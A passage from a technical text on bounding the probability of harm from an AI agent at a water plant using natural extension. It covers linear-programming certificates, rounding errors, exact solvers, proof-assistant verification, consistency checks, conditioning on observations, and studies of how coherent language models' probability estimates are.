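This independence is valuable when the solver is large. In *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*, Hojny, Besançon and colleagues (2025) consider it currently impossible to formally verify a program as complex as their solver SCIP, so they have it write a certificate that other programs can check. The format comes from *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (2016). A certificate lists the constraints, then the inequality to prove, then the multipliers that derive it, so checking it requires no knowledge of dual programs.

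Checking a certificate also takes little computation. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), checking time grows only in proportion to the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions. The whole certificate for the plant is 0.3, 0 and 1, which is short enough to meet the Level 10 standard of Dalrymple and colleagues, a proof that people can read and check. However, the check must cover every atom, which is a problem when a model has too many atoms to list.

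The primal point is still useful alongside the certificate because it shows the most that a better certificate could lower the bound. In *Verified Linear Programming via Tolerance-Aware Precision Boosting*, Casablanca, Sidaway and colleagues (2026) use a certificate made of a primal point and a dual point that pass an exact check and whose values differ by at most a chosen amount δ. If the early-stopping solver had also supplied the multipliers 1, 0 and 0, the pair would have placed the upper probability of harm between 0.004 and 0.02. The verifier could then have accepted 0.02 as a sound bound or requested more computation.

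A certificate covers only the numbers in the program. *RPX* (2026), a system that certifies how AI agents rewrite optimisation problems, has the same limit. Its guarantee relates one numerical model to another, and whether a model faithfully translates a description in words needs separate validation. For the plant, the multipliers prove only that the three inequalities imply P(H) ≤ 0.006. A careful verifier therefore rebuilds the list of atoms and the inequalities from the written assessments before checking the multipliers.

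### Rounding errors

Most solvers use floating-point arithmetic, which stores about 16 significant digits and rounds after every operation. It can't store 0.3 exactly, so it stores a number slightly below 0.3. Solvers also accept small violations of the constraints, commonly up to about one millionth.

A tolerance of this size makes little difference when the answer is 0.006, but harms worth bounding can be much rarer. If the limit on P(F) were 2 in 100 million, the upper probability of harm would be 6 in a billion. A solver could then return the correct multipliers with a = −0.000001, because every dual constraint would fail by only 0.000001, and the reported "upper bound" would be negative.

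Rounding can also make a solver report that a feasible linear program is infeasible. Casablanca and colleagues tested solvers on a family of numerically difficult linear programs, all of which have solutions, and the widely used commercial solver Gurobi declared every one infeasible. In natural extension, this error would lead engineers to conclude wrongly that their assessments contradict one another. The test programs have far more extreme coefficients than a typical safety model, so the result doesn't indicate how often the error would occur in such models.

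Rounding the inputs can also leave the linear program with no solution. Troffaes and Hable give an example with two atoms whose upper probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3. Exactly one distribution satisfies both limits, and none does if a computer rounds either limit down by any amount. Upper limits that must be rounded should therefore be rounded up, but it is better to keep them as fractions, as SCIP's exact mode does from the moment it reads the file.

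### Repairing the multipliers

Slightly wrong multipliers are easy to repair. Suppose a solver returns 0.2999, 0 and 1 for the plant, with a = 0. The dual value is 0.02 × 0.2999 = 0.005998. This isn't a sound bound, because it is below the true upper probability. In the atom-by-atom check, the weighted sum is 0.9999 with both F and G, where it should be at least 1, and −0.0001 with F but not G, where it should be at least 0. Raising a to 0.0001 corrects both shortfalls and gives a sound bound of 0.006098, slightly above the true upper probability.

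The repair works for any multipliers. The verifier sets negative ones to 0, converts the rest to exact fractions, and takes for a the largest shortfall on any atom. The result is

bound = Σi λi·bi + max over atoms j of (h(j) − Σi λi·gi(j))

This formula gives a sound bound for every choice of nonnegative λi, and the dual program minimizes the bound over these choices. A verifier who uses the formula never has to reject a certificate, because bad multipliers only produce a high bound.

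The repair can't fail, because probabilities sum to 1. Raising a by some amount therefore raises the weighted sum on every atom, and the objective, by exactly that amount. For general linear programs, SCIP has a comparable repair called bound shift, but Hojny and colleagues note that it can fail when a variable has no finite limit.

For very rare harms, raising a may loosen the bound too much. Correcting a shortfall of one in a million this way would add one in a million to the bound, which is far more than an upper probability of 6 in a billion. Raising the multiplier on an assessment that covers the affected atoms loosens the bound less. In the example with 0.2999, both shortfalls lie inside F, so the verifier can raise the multiplier on P(F) by 0.0001 instead. This adds 0.0001 × 0.02 = 0.000002 to the bound and brings it back to exactly 0.006.

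Another method recovers the exact optimum from a solver's approximate one. Rounding the solver's output to nearby fractions can break the constraints, as *Co-Designing Quantum Codes with Transversal Diagonal Gates via Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes for programs that arise in quantum code design. The paper instead uses the output only to identify which unknowns are nonzero, solves for those exactly as a system of linear equations, and accepts the result only if it satisfies every constraint exactly.

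For the plant, the output 0.2999, 0 and 1 suggests that a and the multiplier on P(G) are 0 and that the constraints for the two atoms inside F hold with equality. Writing λ1 for the multiplier on P(F) and λ3 for the one on the conditional assessment, the equations are

λ1 + 0.7·λ3 = 1 and λ1 − 0.3·λ3 = 0

Subtracting one equation from the other gives λ3 = 1, and then λ1 = 0.3. When the assessments are consistent and the data are rational, an exact solution with rational multipliers always exists.

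### Exact solvers

Some solvers return exact answers themselves. The most direct way is to do all the arithmetic in fractions, but the fractions can grow very long. The exact mode of the free solver GLPK solved none of Casablanca and colleagues' hard test programs within six hours.

Faster exact solvers compute mostly in floating-point arithmetic and then check the result in fractions. QSopt_ex increases the number of digits until the answer passes this exact check. Casablanca and colleagues built their solver, Delpi, on QSopt_ex and proved that enough digits and a small enough tolerance always lead to the same decisions as exact arithmetic. They have not checked this proof with a proof assistant, but users don't need to rely on it because every answer Delpi returns has passed the check in fractions.

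SoPlex, the solver inside SCIP, can use iterative refinement instead. Graven and Nannicini (2026) explain the idea with a system of equations in *Solution Size Growth as an Obstacle to Iterative Refinement for Linear Optimization*. A solver first finds an answer with two correct digits and computes exactly how far it is from satisfying the equations. It then scales up this gap, solves for a correction in the same way, and adds the correction to get four correct digits. Graven and Nannicini also construct linear programs on which the corrections grow exponentially. This growth would slow some quantum algorithms, but it adds almost nothing to the running time of the simplex method, which depends on the number of digits in the corrections and not on their size.

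Exact solvers may simplify a problem before they solve it. SCIP's certificate covers only the simplified version, because the certificate format can't yet express the simplification steps. Engineers should therefore test the multipliers against their original assessments. They can do this with the bound formula, which doesn't depend on what the solver did.

### Machine-checked proofs

A checking program can have bugs too, but proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle can remove most of this risk. They accept a theorem only if a small trusted core, the kernel, has verified every step.

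The approach goes back to computer-assisted proofs in geometry. *A proof of the dodecahedral conjecture*, which concerns the smallest possible cell around a ball in a packing of equal balls, relies on several hundred linear programs. The proof doesn't require trust in the commercial software that solved them, because the software supplies dual certificates. Steven Obua proved in Isabelle the lemma that turns a certificate into a bound, so checking a bound only requires multiplying matrices.

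*Improved bounds for universal convex covers of unit arcs* (2026) is a more recent example, and it uses Lean to check the whole chain from certificate to bound. Search programs use floating-point arithmetic to find certificates made of fractions. Lean's kernel then verifies the certificates and the theorem that a valid certificate implies the bound, so errors in the search programs can't affect the result. One of the paper's two bounds took more than 24,000 automatically generated Lean files. The plant's bound needs only one line, because Lean's standard tactic for linear arithmetic, linarith, searches for the multipliers itself and checks them exactly.

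Researchers have also verified solvers. Parsert (2024), in *Linear Programming in Isabelle/HOL*, combines the primal constraints, the dual constraints and the condition that the primal value is at least the dual value into one system of inequalities. The primal value is at most the dual value by weak duality, so any solution of the system is optimal for both problems. Isabelle checks the proof and generates a working Haskell program.

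Strong duality has several formal proofs. *Pursuit of Truth and Beauty in Lean 4* (2026) lists work by René Thiemann in Isabelle and by Xavier Allamigeon and Ricardo Katz in the proof assistant Rocq. Dvorak and Kolmogorov proved it in Lean for a class of number systems that includes the rational numbers. These proofs guarantee that a tight certificate exists. A verifier who has a certificate needs only weak duality to check it, so a verified checker is more useful for safety work than a proof of strong duality. One exists for SCIP's certificates, built on the verified compiler CakeML.

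### Software

The Python library improb does natural extension directly, and Troffaes and Hable, in *Computation*, recommend it as an implementation of the standard algorithms. The documentation page improb's *Polyhedral Lower Previsions* describes a class that accepts bounds on any gamble, conditional or not, and can calculate in exact fractions. With a, b, c and d for the plant's four atoms, the model takes a few lines:

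```
lpr = LowPoly(pspace='abcd', number_type='fraction')
lpr.set_upper({'a': 1, 'b': 1}, '0.02')
lpr.set_upper({'a': 1, 'c': 1}, '0.05')
lpr.set_upper({'a': 1}, '0.3', event='ab')
lpr.get_upper({'a': 1})
```

The last line computes the upper probability of harm, which is 3/500, or 0.006. The class can also check whether the assessments avoid sure loss, and it handles conditioning events that may have probability 0.

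The library's documentation uses the syntax of Python 2, which its developers stopped supporting in 2020, so the code may need changes to run on current installations. The model also has to contain every atom explicitly. The most important limit for certification is that none of the documented methods of this class returns multipliers, so a user gets an exact number without a proof of it.

General solvers fill this gap. The function linprog in the Python library SciPy returns multipliers along with the solution. It always minimises, so engineers maximise x1 by entering −x1 as the objective, and the multipliers come back with reversed signs, as −0.3, 0 and −1. After restoring the signs, they can convert the multipliers to fractions and apply the bound formula in about ten lines of Python. Delpi has a Python package for cases where floating-point solvers struggle, and SCIP suits projects that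 need a certificate file for an outside reviewer. For a model the size of the water plant, linprog and a short exact check are enough. A reviewer has to read only the check, not the rest of the software.

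## Checking that the assessments are consistent and the answer stable

Engineers first check that the assessments don't contradict one another, because a certificate proves nothing if they do. They should also check that the bound is stable, meaning that a tiny change in the assessments, such as rounding the last digit, moves it only slightly.

### Sure loss, uniform loss and coherence

The weakest form of consistency is *avoiding sure loss*, which requires at least one distribution that satisfies every assessment. Equivalently, no combination of bets at the engineers' prices makes them lose money on every atom. *Improved Linear Programming Methods for Checking Avoiding Sure Loss* (Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado, 2018) gives linear programs for both conditions. A solver that searches for losing bets can stop at the first combination with any sure loss, because raising the stakes can make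 the loss arbitrarily large. On large problems, the paper's improved primal-dual method, which moves through the interior of the feasible region instead of along its corners, ran at least three times as fast as the alternatives.

No solver is needed if the engineers at least break even on every bet when one particular atom occurs, because a distribution with all its weight on that atom then satisfies all the assessments. At the water plant, "neither" is such an atom, since every upper limit holds when the agent orders no overdose and the guard works. The same is true of any model that contains only upper limits on failures and has an atom without failures. Such limits can't contradict one another, however wrong they are, because a contradiction requires a lower limit or an exact value.

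Conditional assessments can be contradictory and still avoid sure loss. Walley and colleagues give the example of someone who assesses the probability of A given B as at least 0.6 and that of not-A given B as at least 0.5. This person would pay 60 cents for a bet that returns 1 euro if A occurs and 50 cents for one that returns 1 euro if it doesn't, with both bets called off unless B occurs. If B occurs, the person pays 1.10 euros and gets back 1 euro. If B doesn't occur, no money changes hands, so the loss isn't sure. The linear program therefore accepts the two assessments, as it did those of the two engineers who disagreed about the guard.

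Walley and colleagues therefore use a stricter condition, *avoiding uniform loss*. It rules out any combination of bets that loses money whenever at least one of them goes ahead. The two conditions are equivalent if all the assessments are unconditional, or if the assessments imply that every conditioning event has positive probability. The plant's assessments allow P(F) = 0, so its engineers need the stricter check.

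Assessments are *coherent* if they are consistent and none can be tightened using the others. The plant's three limits are coherent because each of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.3 is reached by some distribution in the credal set. Adding P(H) ≤ 0.01 would leave the assessments consistent but not coherent, since the others already imply P(H) ≤ 0.006. To check coherence, Walley and colleagues compute the natural extension of each assessment and compare it with the stated number.

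Incoherence of this kind does not invalidate the bound, but it can indicate a mistake. In one version of the football example, the assessor sets team X's upper probability of winning after a certain pattern of results at 1, and the other assessments reduce it to 0.625. If one of those other assessments had been 0.65 instead of 0.625, the upper probability would have stayed at 1. After such a large reduction, it is worth asking the assessor which number to keep.

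### Two algorithms for uniform loss

Suppose that every assessment is a lower limit ci on the probability of Ai given Bi. (An upper limit on an event is a lower limit on its complement.) The corresponding bet is Gi = Bi·(Ai − ci), where Ai and Bi equal 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise. The assessments incur uniform loss if there are stakes λi ≥ 0, not all zero, and some ε > 0 such that

Σi λi·(Gi + ε·Bi) ≤ 0 on every atom.

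For the limits of 0.6 and 0.5 with stakes of 1, the left side is −0.1 + 2ε if B occurs and 0 otherwise, so the loss can be detected with any ε up to 0.05. Setting ε to 0 would wrongly flag some consistent assessments. For example, it is consistent to assess only that A is certain given B, but a bet on this at price 1 can never win anything, so it satisfies the inequality with ε = 0.

This isn't a linear program because ε multiplies the unknown stakes, so Algorithm 1 fixes ε at a very small value and solves the resulting linear program. Walley and colleagues used values between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻¹⁰, larger than the solver's rounding errors but much smaller than the rounding in the assessments. If the program finds stakes, the assessments are certainly inconsistent. If it finds none, the engineers run it again with ε = 0. If it still finds none, the assessments are certainly consistent.

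The remaining case, where stakes exist at 0 but not at the small ε, is usually harmless, but the assessments can still contradict each other. In an example from Walley and colleagues with a chain of nested events, five assessments with two decimals each imply that the innermost event has probability at most 0.06249999, while a sixth requires at least 1/16 (0.0625). Algorithm 1 does not detect the contradiction with ε = 10⁻⁷ but does with 10⁻⁸.

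Algorithm 2 needs no ε and always gives the right answer:

1. Give each assessment a marker τi between 0 and 1, and maximise the sum of the markers subject to Σi λi·Gi + Σi τi·Bi ≤ 0 on every atom. At the optimum, every marker is 0 or 1.
2. Drop the assessments whose marker is 0, because they can't be part of a uniform loss.
3. Repeat with the remaining assessments until all the markers are 1, which means that these assessments incur uniform loss, or until none remain, which means that the original set is consistent.

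The check takes at most as many linear programs as there are assessments. For the limits of 0.6 and 0.5, both markers reach 1 in the first round, with stakes of 20. For the plant, all three markers are 0 in the first round, so its assessments are consistent.

### A contradiction at the water plant

Suppose the plant's incident log shows overdoses reaching the water in at least 1 percent of runs, so the engineers add P(H) ≥ 0.01. The other assessments imply P(H) ≤ 0.006, and the solver reports that no distribution satisfies all four. The proof is again a set of multipliers: 1 on the new assessment, 0.3 on P(F), 1 on P(G given F) and 0 on P(G). With F and H as gambles,

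1·(H − 0.01) + 0.3·(0.02 − F) + 1·(0.3·F − H) = −0.004.

If the three assessments were true, each bracket would have an expectation of at least 0, and so would the sum. But the sum is −0.004 on every atom, so at least one of the three assessments is false. The limit on P(G) has multiplier 0, so it does not contribute to the contradiction.

Algorithm 2 is less helpful for this diagnosis because it returns the *largest* inconsistent set. Once there is a sure loss, large enough stakes on the three assessments also cover the marker for P(G), so the algorithm lists all four.

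The multipliers can't show which of the three assessments is false. The engineers have to find out, for instance by checking whether the log and the model use different definitions of an overdose, or whether the orders injected in the guard's test were easier to block than real ones.

### Automatic repairs

If an investigation has to wait, several methods can restore consistency automatically. Walley and colleagues suggest lowering every lower probability by the same amount, which widens all the limits equally. For the plant, the smallest sufficient amount ε satisfies

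(0.02 + ε)·(0.3 + ε) = 0.01 − ε,

which gives ε ≈ 0.00302. The problem isn't linear, because widening the conditional limit multiplies ε by the unknown P(F). Bisection solves it: the engineers try a value, check consistency, and halve the interval that contains the answer. Walley and colleagues find it a little more natural to lower every lower probability by the same *percentage*, which for the plant is 1.2 percent.

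Hansen and colleagues instead minimise the total widening, with an optional weight on each assessment to protect those the engineers trust more. This is a linear program if conditional assessments are relaxed in their linear form. Its solutions tend to put the whole change on one assessment. With equal weights, one solution changes only one bound, from 0.01 to 0.006. Another solution with the same total widening relaxes the conditional constraint by 0.004, which raises the guard's limit from 0.3 to 0.5 when P(F) is 0.02. Hansen and colleagues also describe a program that deletes as few assessments as possible, using a variable for each one that is 1 if the assessment is deleted and 0 if it is kept. For the plant, deleting any one of the three conflicting assessments is enough.

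Quaeghebeur proposes a more cautious correction in *Characterizing coherence, correcting incoherence*. The method finds all the ways to restore coherence by loosening the assessments no more than necessary, then gives each assessment its loosest value among them. It treats all assessments equally, and its result gets vaguer as the contradiction gets worse. Its computing time seems to grow exponentially with the number of assessments, and Quaeghebeur considered it fast enough for interactive use with up to five.

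| Repair | Change at the plant | Upper probability of harm afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Equal widening | All limits by 0.00302 | 0.0070 |
| Percentage widening | All lower probabilities by 1.2 percent | 0.0099 |
| Least total widening, equal weights | P(H) ≥ 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Least total widening, with weight 10 on the log and the guard's test | P(F) ≤ 0.033 | 0.010 |
| Deleting one assessment | P(H), P(G given F) or P(F) | 0.006, 0.02 or 0.05 |
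| Quaeghebeur's correction | P(H) ≥ 0.006, P(F) ≤ 0.033, conditional constraint relaxed by 0.004 | 0.014 |

The results range from 0.006 to 0.05, so the choice of repair affects the answer more than most of the evidence does. Only deletion gives a guaranteed bound. If at most one assessment is false, it must be one of the three involved in the contradiction, so the highest of the three results from deleting each in turn, 0.05, is a sound upper bound. The other methods produce a compromise that no evidence supports.

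### Probabilities from language models

Engineers who lack data may ask a language model for some of the numbers. Several recent studies have tested whether such numbers are consistent.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models how likely a stock's next daily return was to fall in various ranges. They divided the possible returns into four bins and asked about each of the 14 events that these bins can form, each in a new session. A linear program then computed the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee per unit staked. This profit is also the smallest amount by which unconditional assessments must be widened, if all are widened equally, for some single distribution to fit them. In one case, a model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 but gave their union 0.8167. The union's probability exceeds the sum of the other two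 by 0.0334, and dividing this gap equally among the three probabilities gives a profit of 0.011.

The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, but the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Questions that linked two stocks or several days increased the inconsistency, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) had already scored forecasts by a bettor's guaranteed profit. It tested particular relations such as negation, while Andrews and Sarkar's program checks every relation that the chosen events imply.

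Models can give inconsistent probabilities even to a statement and its negation. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested 480 such pairs, whose probabilities should sum to 1. For Jev, a model built to return probabilities instead of text, the sums were off by 0.064 on average. For the language model Qwen3.8-27B, they were off by 0.122 when it wrote its probabilities out, and by 0.293 when the researchers read them from the likelihood of its first word. With the second method, it rejected both statements in 196 pairs. *OptimismBench* (2026) found that five models gave a joint event a higher probability than one of its parts in 0 to 10 percent of cases, but broke the expected order in 28 to 33 percent of dose-response cases. Answers to questions about chlorine doses might be inconsistent in the same way.

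Newer models do better, at least when the question contains all the numbers. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven frontier models 1,590 prompts each to test whether their estimates obeyed the law of total probability. Each model estimated the probability of an event directly, and also the probabilities of a hidden cause and of the event given each state of that cause. The direct estimates differed from those calculated from the other probabilities by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. On a log-odds scale, the average gaps ranged from 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5. All seven models were nearly exact on synthetic problems that stated every probability, and most of the gaps came from verbal descriptions and claims with several parts.

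In four of the seven models, Potash found inconsistencies that persisted when the question was reworded, so averaging repeated answers would not remove them. Longer reasoning made no clear difference. Within every model, more inconsistent answers were further from the truth, so engineers can use inconsistency as a warning sign. But they can't use it to choose between the direct answer and the combined one, since the combined answer was closer to the truth in only 39 to 49 percent of cases.

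Training can reduce inconsistency. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) found that a bettor could make a guaranteed profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked against models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Training against a simulated bettor cut the profit on negations about a hundredfold. Half of the first training runs ended with uninformative answers, which Dragonevskiy fixed by adding a term that rewards calibration. At 7 billion parameters, the trained model was almost perfectly consistent, but it was also almost totally confident on most items. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) leaves the model unchanged and extracts more coherent probabilities from its internal representations by imposing the axioms of probability.

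For natural extension, asking a model for intervals is safer than asking for exact values, because no distribution fits exact values that are even slightly inconsistent. Intervals avoid sure loss as long as at least one distribution satisfies all of them. The engineers should also ask redundant questions, about negations and unions as well as the events they need. If they ask only for upper limits on failures, the answers will pass every consistency check, so the checks will be uninformative.

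### When a tiny change moves the answer

Consistent assessments can still give an unreliable answer. Troffaes and Hable show this with an example adapted from the mathematician Stephen Robinson. It has four atoms, a, b, c and d, with probabilities xa, xb, xc and xd, and two assessments:

- xa + (2/3)·xb + 2·xd ≤ 1/2
- xb + 3·xc ≤ 3/2

The gamble pays 2 on b and c and nothing otherwise. Its upper expectation is 2, which the distribution with xb = 3/4 and xc = 1/4 attains.

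If someone enters 2/3 as 0.667, the answer drops from 2 to 1. With exactly 2/3, adding a third of the second assessment to the first gives xa + xb + xc + 2·xd ≤ 1. Since the four probabilities sum to 1, xd must be 0 and both assessments must hold with equality. If the coefficient is 2/3 + ε, the same sum gives ε·xb + xd ≤ 0, which forces xb to be 0 as well for any ε > 0. The only distribution left has xa = xc = 1/2, and its expectation is 1. Entering 0.666 would have left the answer at 2. In a safety model, rounding to 0.667 would have halved the reported upper expectation, with no warning from the solver.

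Troffaes and Hable prove that natural extension is stable exactly when some distribution satisfies every assessment with strict inequality. Equivalently, the assessments still avoid sure loss when we tighten all the limits at once by a small enough amount. Another equivalent condition is that the assessments avoid sure loss and every assessed gamble's lower expectation is strictly below its upper expectation. The four-atom example fails all three conditions because its assessments can only hold with equality.

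Exact values always fail the test too if the engineers enter them as pairs of inequalities, because neither inequality can hold strictly. Writing the pair as one equation often fixes this. Troffaes and Hable call a system that passes the test and has the same solutions as the original a *stable representation*, and they prove that one exists exactly when every atom has a positive upper probability. The four-atom example has none, because d has probability 0 in every solution. Solvers commonly detect inequalities that can only hold with equality and rewrite them as equations, but Troffaes and Hable advise checking with the assessor that the equality was intended.

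The water plant's assessments pass the test because x1 = 0.001, x2 = 0.009, x3 = 0.01 and x4 = 0.98 give P(F) = 0.01, P(G) = 0.011 and P(G given F) = 0.1, all strictly below their limits. The theorem covers the conditional assessment here because the assessment's linear form is an ordinary limit on the expectation of a gamble. Raising each of the plant's three limits by 0.0001 raises the harm bound only from 0.006 to about 0.00603.

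The repaired plant from the previous example fails the test because the repair widened its bounds by the smallest possible amount. If a distribution satisfied them all with room to spare, a smaller widening would have been enough. This equal widening of 0.00302 fixes P(H) at about 0.0070, but that precision comes from the repair, not from evidence. Rounding the widening down to 0.0030 makes the assessments contradictory again. Widening by 0.004 leaves some room and gives a range for P(H) from 0.006 to 0.0073.

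Troffaes and Hable also offer a general repair, which is to mix the assessments with a vacuous model, one that excludes nothing. Each limit b on a gamble g becomes

(1 − α)·b + α·max g,

where α is a small positive number. The result is stable for any α above 0, and it remains sound because no limit gets tighter. They suggest mixing with a uniform distribution instead if an assessor insists on exact values and no stable representation exists, but that can lower an upper limit, so it is unsuitable for a guarantee.

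The repair works only if α is large enough to outweigh the errors in the numbers. In the four-atom example with 0.667, α = 0.001 restores the answer of 2, but α = 0.00001 gives about 1.08. However, the mixture also adds almost all of α to the probability of harm, so for the plant, α = 0.001 raises the bound from 0.006 to about 0.007. For much rarer harms, the engineers would do better to find the assessments that have no room to spare and loosen only those.

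## Conditioning on what has been observed

Operators usually know something about the run in question. Suppose a self-test at the water plant shows that the guard has failed. The engineers want the upper probability that the agent has ordered an overdose given that failure, which is the largest value of P(F given G) that their assessments allow. A change of variables turns this into an ordinary linear program. The program is reliable if the assessments imply a positive probability for the observation. If they don't, it can return a risk of 0 even when the evidence rules nothing out.

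### A ratio of two linear functions

In terms of the plant's atoms,

P(F given G) = P(F and G) / P(G) = x1 / (x1 + x3).

The ratio isn't linear in the unknowns, although its numerator and denominator are. In an *assessment* of a conditional probability, the limit on the ratio is a known number, so the engineers can multiply both sides by the denominator and get a linear constraint. Here they want to find the ratio itself. Maximising such a ratio under linear constraints is a *linear-fractional program*.

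Suppose the engineers can add a lower limit, P(G) ≥ 0.04. The numerator is then at most 0.006 and the denominator at least 0.04. One distribution reaches both limits: x1 = 0.006, x2 = 0.014, x3 = 0.034 and x4 = 0.946. The upper probability of an overdose order, given a failed guard, is therefore 0.006/0.04 = 0.15.

In larger models, the distribution with the largest numerator may not have the smallest denominator, so a solver has to handle both at once. The usual method is a change of variables that Hansen and colleagues credit to Charnes and Cooper. It rescales each distribution so that the observed event has total weight 1. Let

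t = 1 / P(G), and yj = t·xj for every atom j.

The objective x1/(x1 + x3) equals t·x1, which is y1. The definition of t becomes y1 + y3 = 1. Multiplying a constraint by t preserves its direction, because t is positive, so P(F) ≤ 0.02 becomes y1 + y2 ≤ 0.02·t. The new program is to maximise y1 subject to

- y1 + y3 = 1 (the observed event has weight 1)
- y1 + y2 ≤ 0.02·t (overdose orders)
- 0.04·t ≤ y1 + y3 ≤ 0.05·t (guard failures)
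- 0.7·y1 − 0.3·y2 ≤ 0 (guard failures given an overdose order)
- y1 + y2 + y3 + y4 = t, with no unknown below 0

The problem is now linear, with one extra unknown, t. The solution is t = 25, y1 = 0.15, y2 = 0.35, y3 = 0.85 and y4 = 23.65. Dividing each yj by 25 gives the worst-case distribution found by hand.

The dual program again supplies a certificate. With F and G as gambles, and FG for their product,

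FG − 0.15·G = 0.3·(F − 0.02) + (FG − 0.3·F) + 0.15·(0.04 − G).

Under any distribution that satisfies the assessments, each bracket on the right has an expectation of at most 0. So P(F and G) ≤ 0.15·P(G), which is the claimed bound. The multipliers are 0.3, 1 and 0.15, and the third is for the new lower limit on P(G).

### Bisection with the generalised Bayes rule

Walley's *generalised Bayes rule* finds the same number without new variables. The engineers guess a value μ for the upper conditional probability and compute the upper expectation of the gamble G·(F − μ). This gamble is a bet on F at price μ, called off unless the guard fails. Its expectation under any one distribution is

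P(G)·(P(F given G) − μ),

so its sign shows whether that distribution's conditional probability is above or below the guess. The upper expectation is positive if μ is too low and negative if μ is too high. As Cozman explains in *Algorithms for Conditioning on Events of Zero Lower Probability*, the value at which the expectation reaches 0 is unique when the conditioning event has a positive lower probability.

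For the plant, with P(G) ≥ 0.04, the upper expectation is 0.006 − 0.04·μ. Setting μ to 0.5 gives −0.014, 0.25 gives −0.004, and 0.125 gives +0.001, so the answer is between 0.125 and 0.25. Ten halvings of the interval from 0 to 1 locate it to within 0.001. Each step is an ordinary linear program in the original unknowns. If the engineers stop early, they should report the upper end of the remaining interval, because the negative result there proves that it is a valid upper bound.

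Dinkelbach's method usually needs fewer steps. It starts from a low guess, finds a distribution that attains the upper expectation, and uses that distribution's conditional probability as the next guess. Starting from 0, a solver might return a distribution with x1 = 0.006 and P(G) = 0.05, which gives 0.12. The second round gives 0.15, and the third confirms it. Each guess comes from a member of the credal set, so it is too low before the last round, and stopping early is unsafe. *Computing with Sets of Probability Measures* (Cozman, da Rocha and de Campos) considers the Charnes–Cooper program the most efficient of these methods in general.

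### Why the observation must not be too rare

Without the lower limit on P(G), the upper probability of an overdose order given a failed guard is 1. The distribution with x1 = 0.006, x2 = 0.014, x3 = 0 and x4 = 0.98 satisfies all three original assessments, and under it the guard fails only when the agent orders an overdose. The lower probability is 0, so the bounds allow any value from 0 to 1.

Safety engineers usually try to show that failures are rare, but a useful bound on the probability of harm given a failure also requires evidence that the failure sometimes happens harmlessly. The plant's original record of 59 checks without a failure can't provide that evidence, because a guard that never fails would produce the same record. Placing the failure rate between 0.04 and 0.05 would take nearly 5,000 checks, with failures in about 4.5 percent of them.

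An observation can widen the bounds even when every prior probability is exact. improb's documentation includes the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors and a host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it. Each door hides the prize with probability 1/3. If nobody has assessed how the host chooses between two empty doors, the probability that the prize is behind the contestant's door becomes an interval from 0 to 1/2 once the host opens a particular door. Switching therefore wins with probability at least 1/2, so it is never worse than staying.

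### When the observation may have probability zero

The bound of 1 for the plant is uninformative but correct. A bound can be more dangerous if the guard's manufacturer states that the guard never lets an overdose through, and the engineers enter this as P(H) ≤ 0. Every distribution with P(G) > 0 then gives P(F given G) = 0/P(G) = 0, so the Charnes–Cooper program returns an upper probability of 0. However, the assessments also allow P(G) = 0, where P(H) = 0 only because the guard never fails. This gives no information about what happens when the guard does fail. The generalised Bayes rule no longer gives a unique answer either, since the upper expectation is 0 for every guess from 0 to 1.

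Natural extension resolves this by returning to bets. As in the check for uniform loss, every assessment is a lower limit ci on the probability of Ai given Bi, and the corresponding bet is Gi = Bi·(Ai − ci). Walley and colleagues define the lower probability of A given B as the supremum of the numbers μ for which some ε > 0 and some stakes λi ≥ 0 satisfy

Σi λi·(Gi + ε·Bi) + μ·B ≤ A·B on every atom.

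The upper probability of a harm given B is then 1 minus the lower probability of "no harm" given B.

The result for the manufacturer's claim depends on ε being positive. As a bet, the claim P(H) ≤ 0 is −H, which loses 1 if the harm occurs and otherwise breaks even. With ε = 0, any stake on this bet satisfies the constraints in the atoms where the guard works, and the claim appears to prove that an overdose order is impossible given a failed guard. With any positive ε, the left side is λ·ε in those atoms and the right side is 0, so the stake λ must be 0. The other assessments don't lower the bound either, so the upper probability of an overdose order given a failed guard is 1.

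### Algorithms 3 to 5

Walley and colleagues give three algorithms for computing this supremum, numbered after the two that check for uniform loss.

Like Algorithm 1, Algorithm 3 fixes ε at a tiny value. It then solves the resulting linear program for the largest μ. Let m(ε) be the result. The constraints become looser as ε shrinks, so m(ε) can only rise or stay the same, and the natural extension is its limit as ε approaches 0 from above. Therefore

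m(ε) ≤ lower probability of no harm given B ≤ m(0),

and subtracting from 1 gives

1 − m(0) ≤ upper probability of harm given B ≤ 1 − m(ε).

The program with ε = 0 can thus understate the risk but never overstate it, while a positive ε can err only on the safe side. Walley and colleagues suggest adopting m(0) if m(0) and m(ε) are practically equal. For a guarantee, the engineers should report 1 − m(ε) even then, because it cannot understate the risk.

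The gap can be as large as 1. In Walley and colleagues' Example 12, someone assesses six exact probabilities involving five events, A1 to A5. One is P(A1) = 0.6, and another is that "A1 does not occur or A2 does" has probability 0.4. The second implies that A1 occurs without A2 with probability 0.6, which is the whole probability of A1, so A1 and A2 occur together with probability 0. The observation B is that either both occurred or neither did, and the assessments allow B to have probability 0. With ε = 0, the program gives an upper probability of 0 that both occurred given B. With each of the seven positive values of ε that Walley and colleagues tried, from 0.1 down to 10⁻⁷, it gives 1, which is the natural extension. If "both occurred" were the harm, the single program would give the harm an upper probability of 0 even though the evidence doesn't rule out any probability for it.

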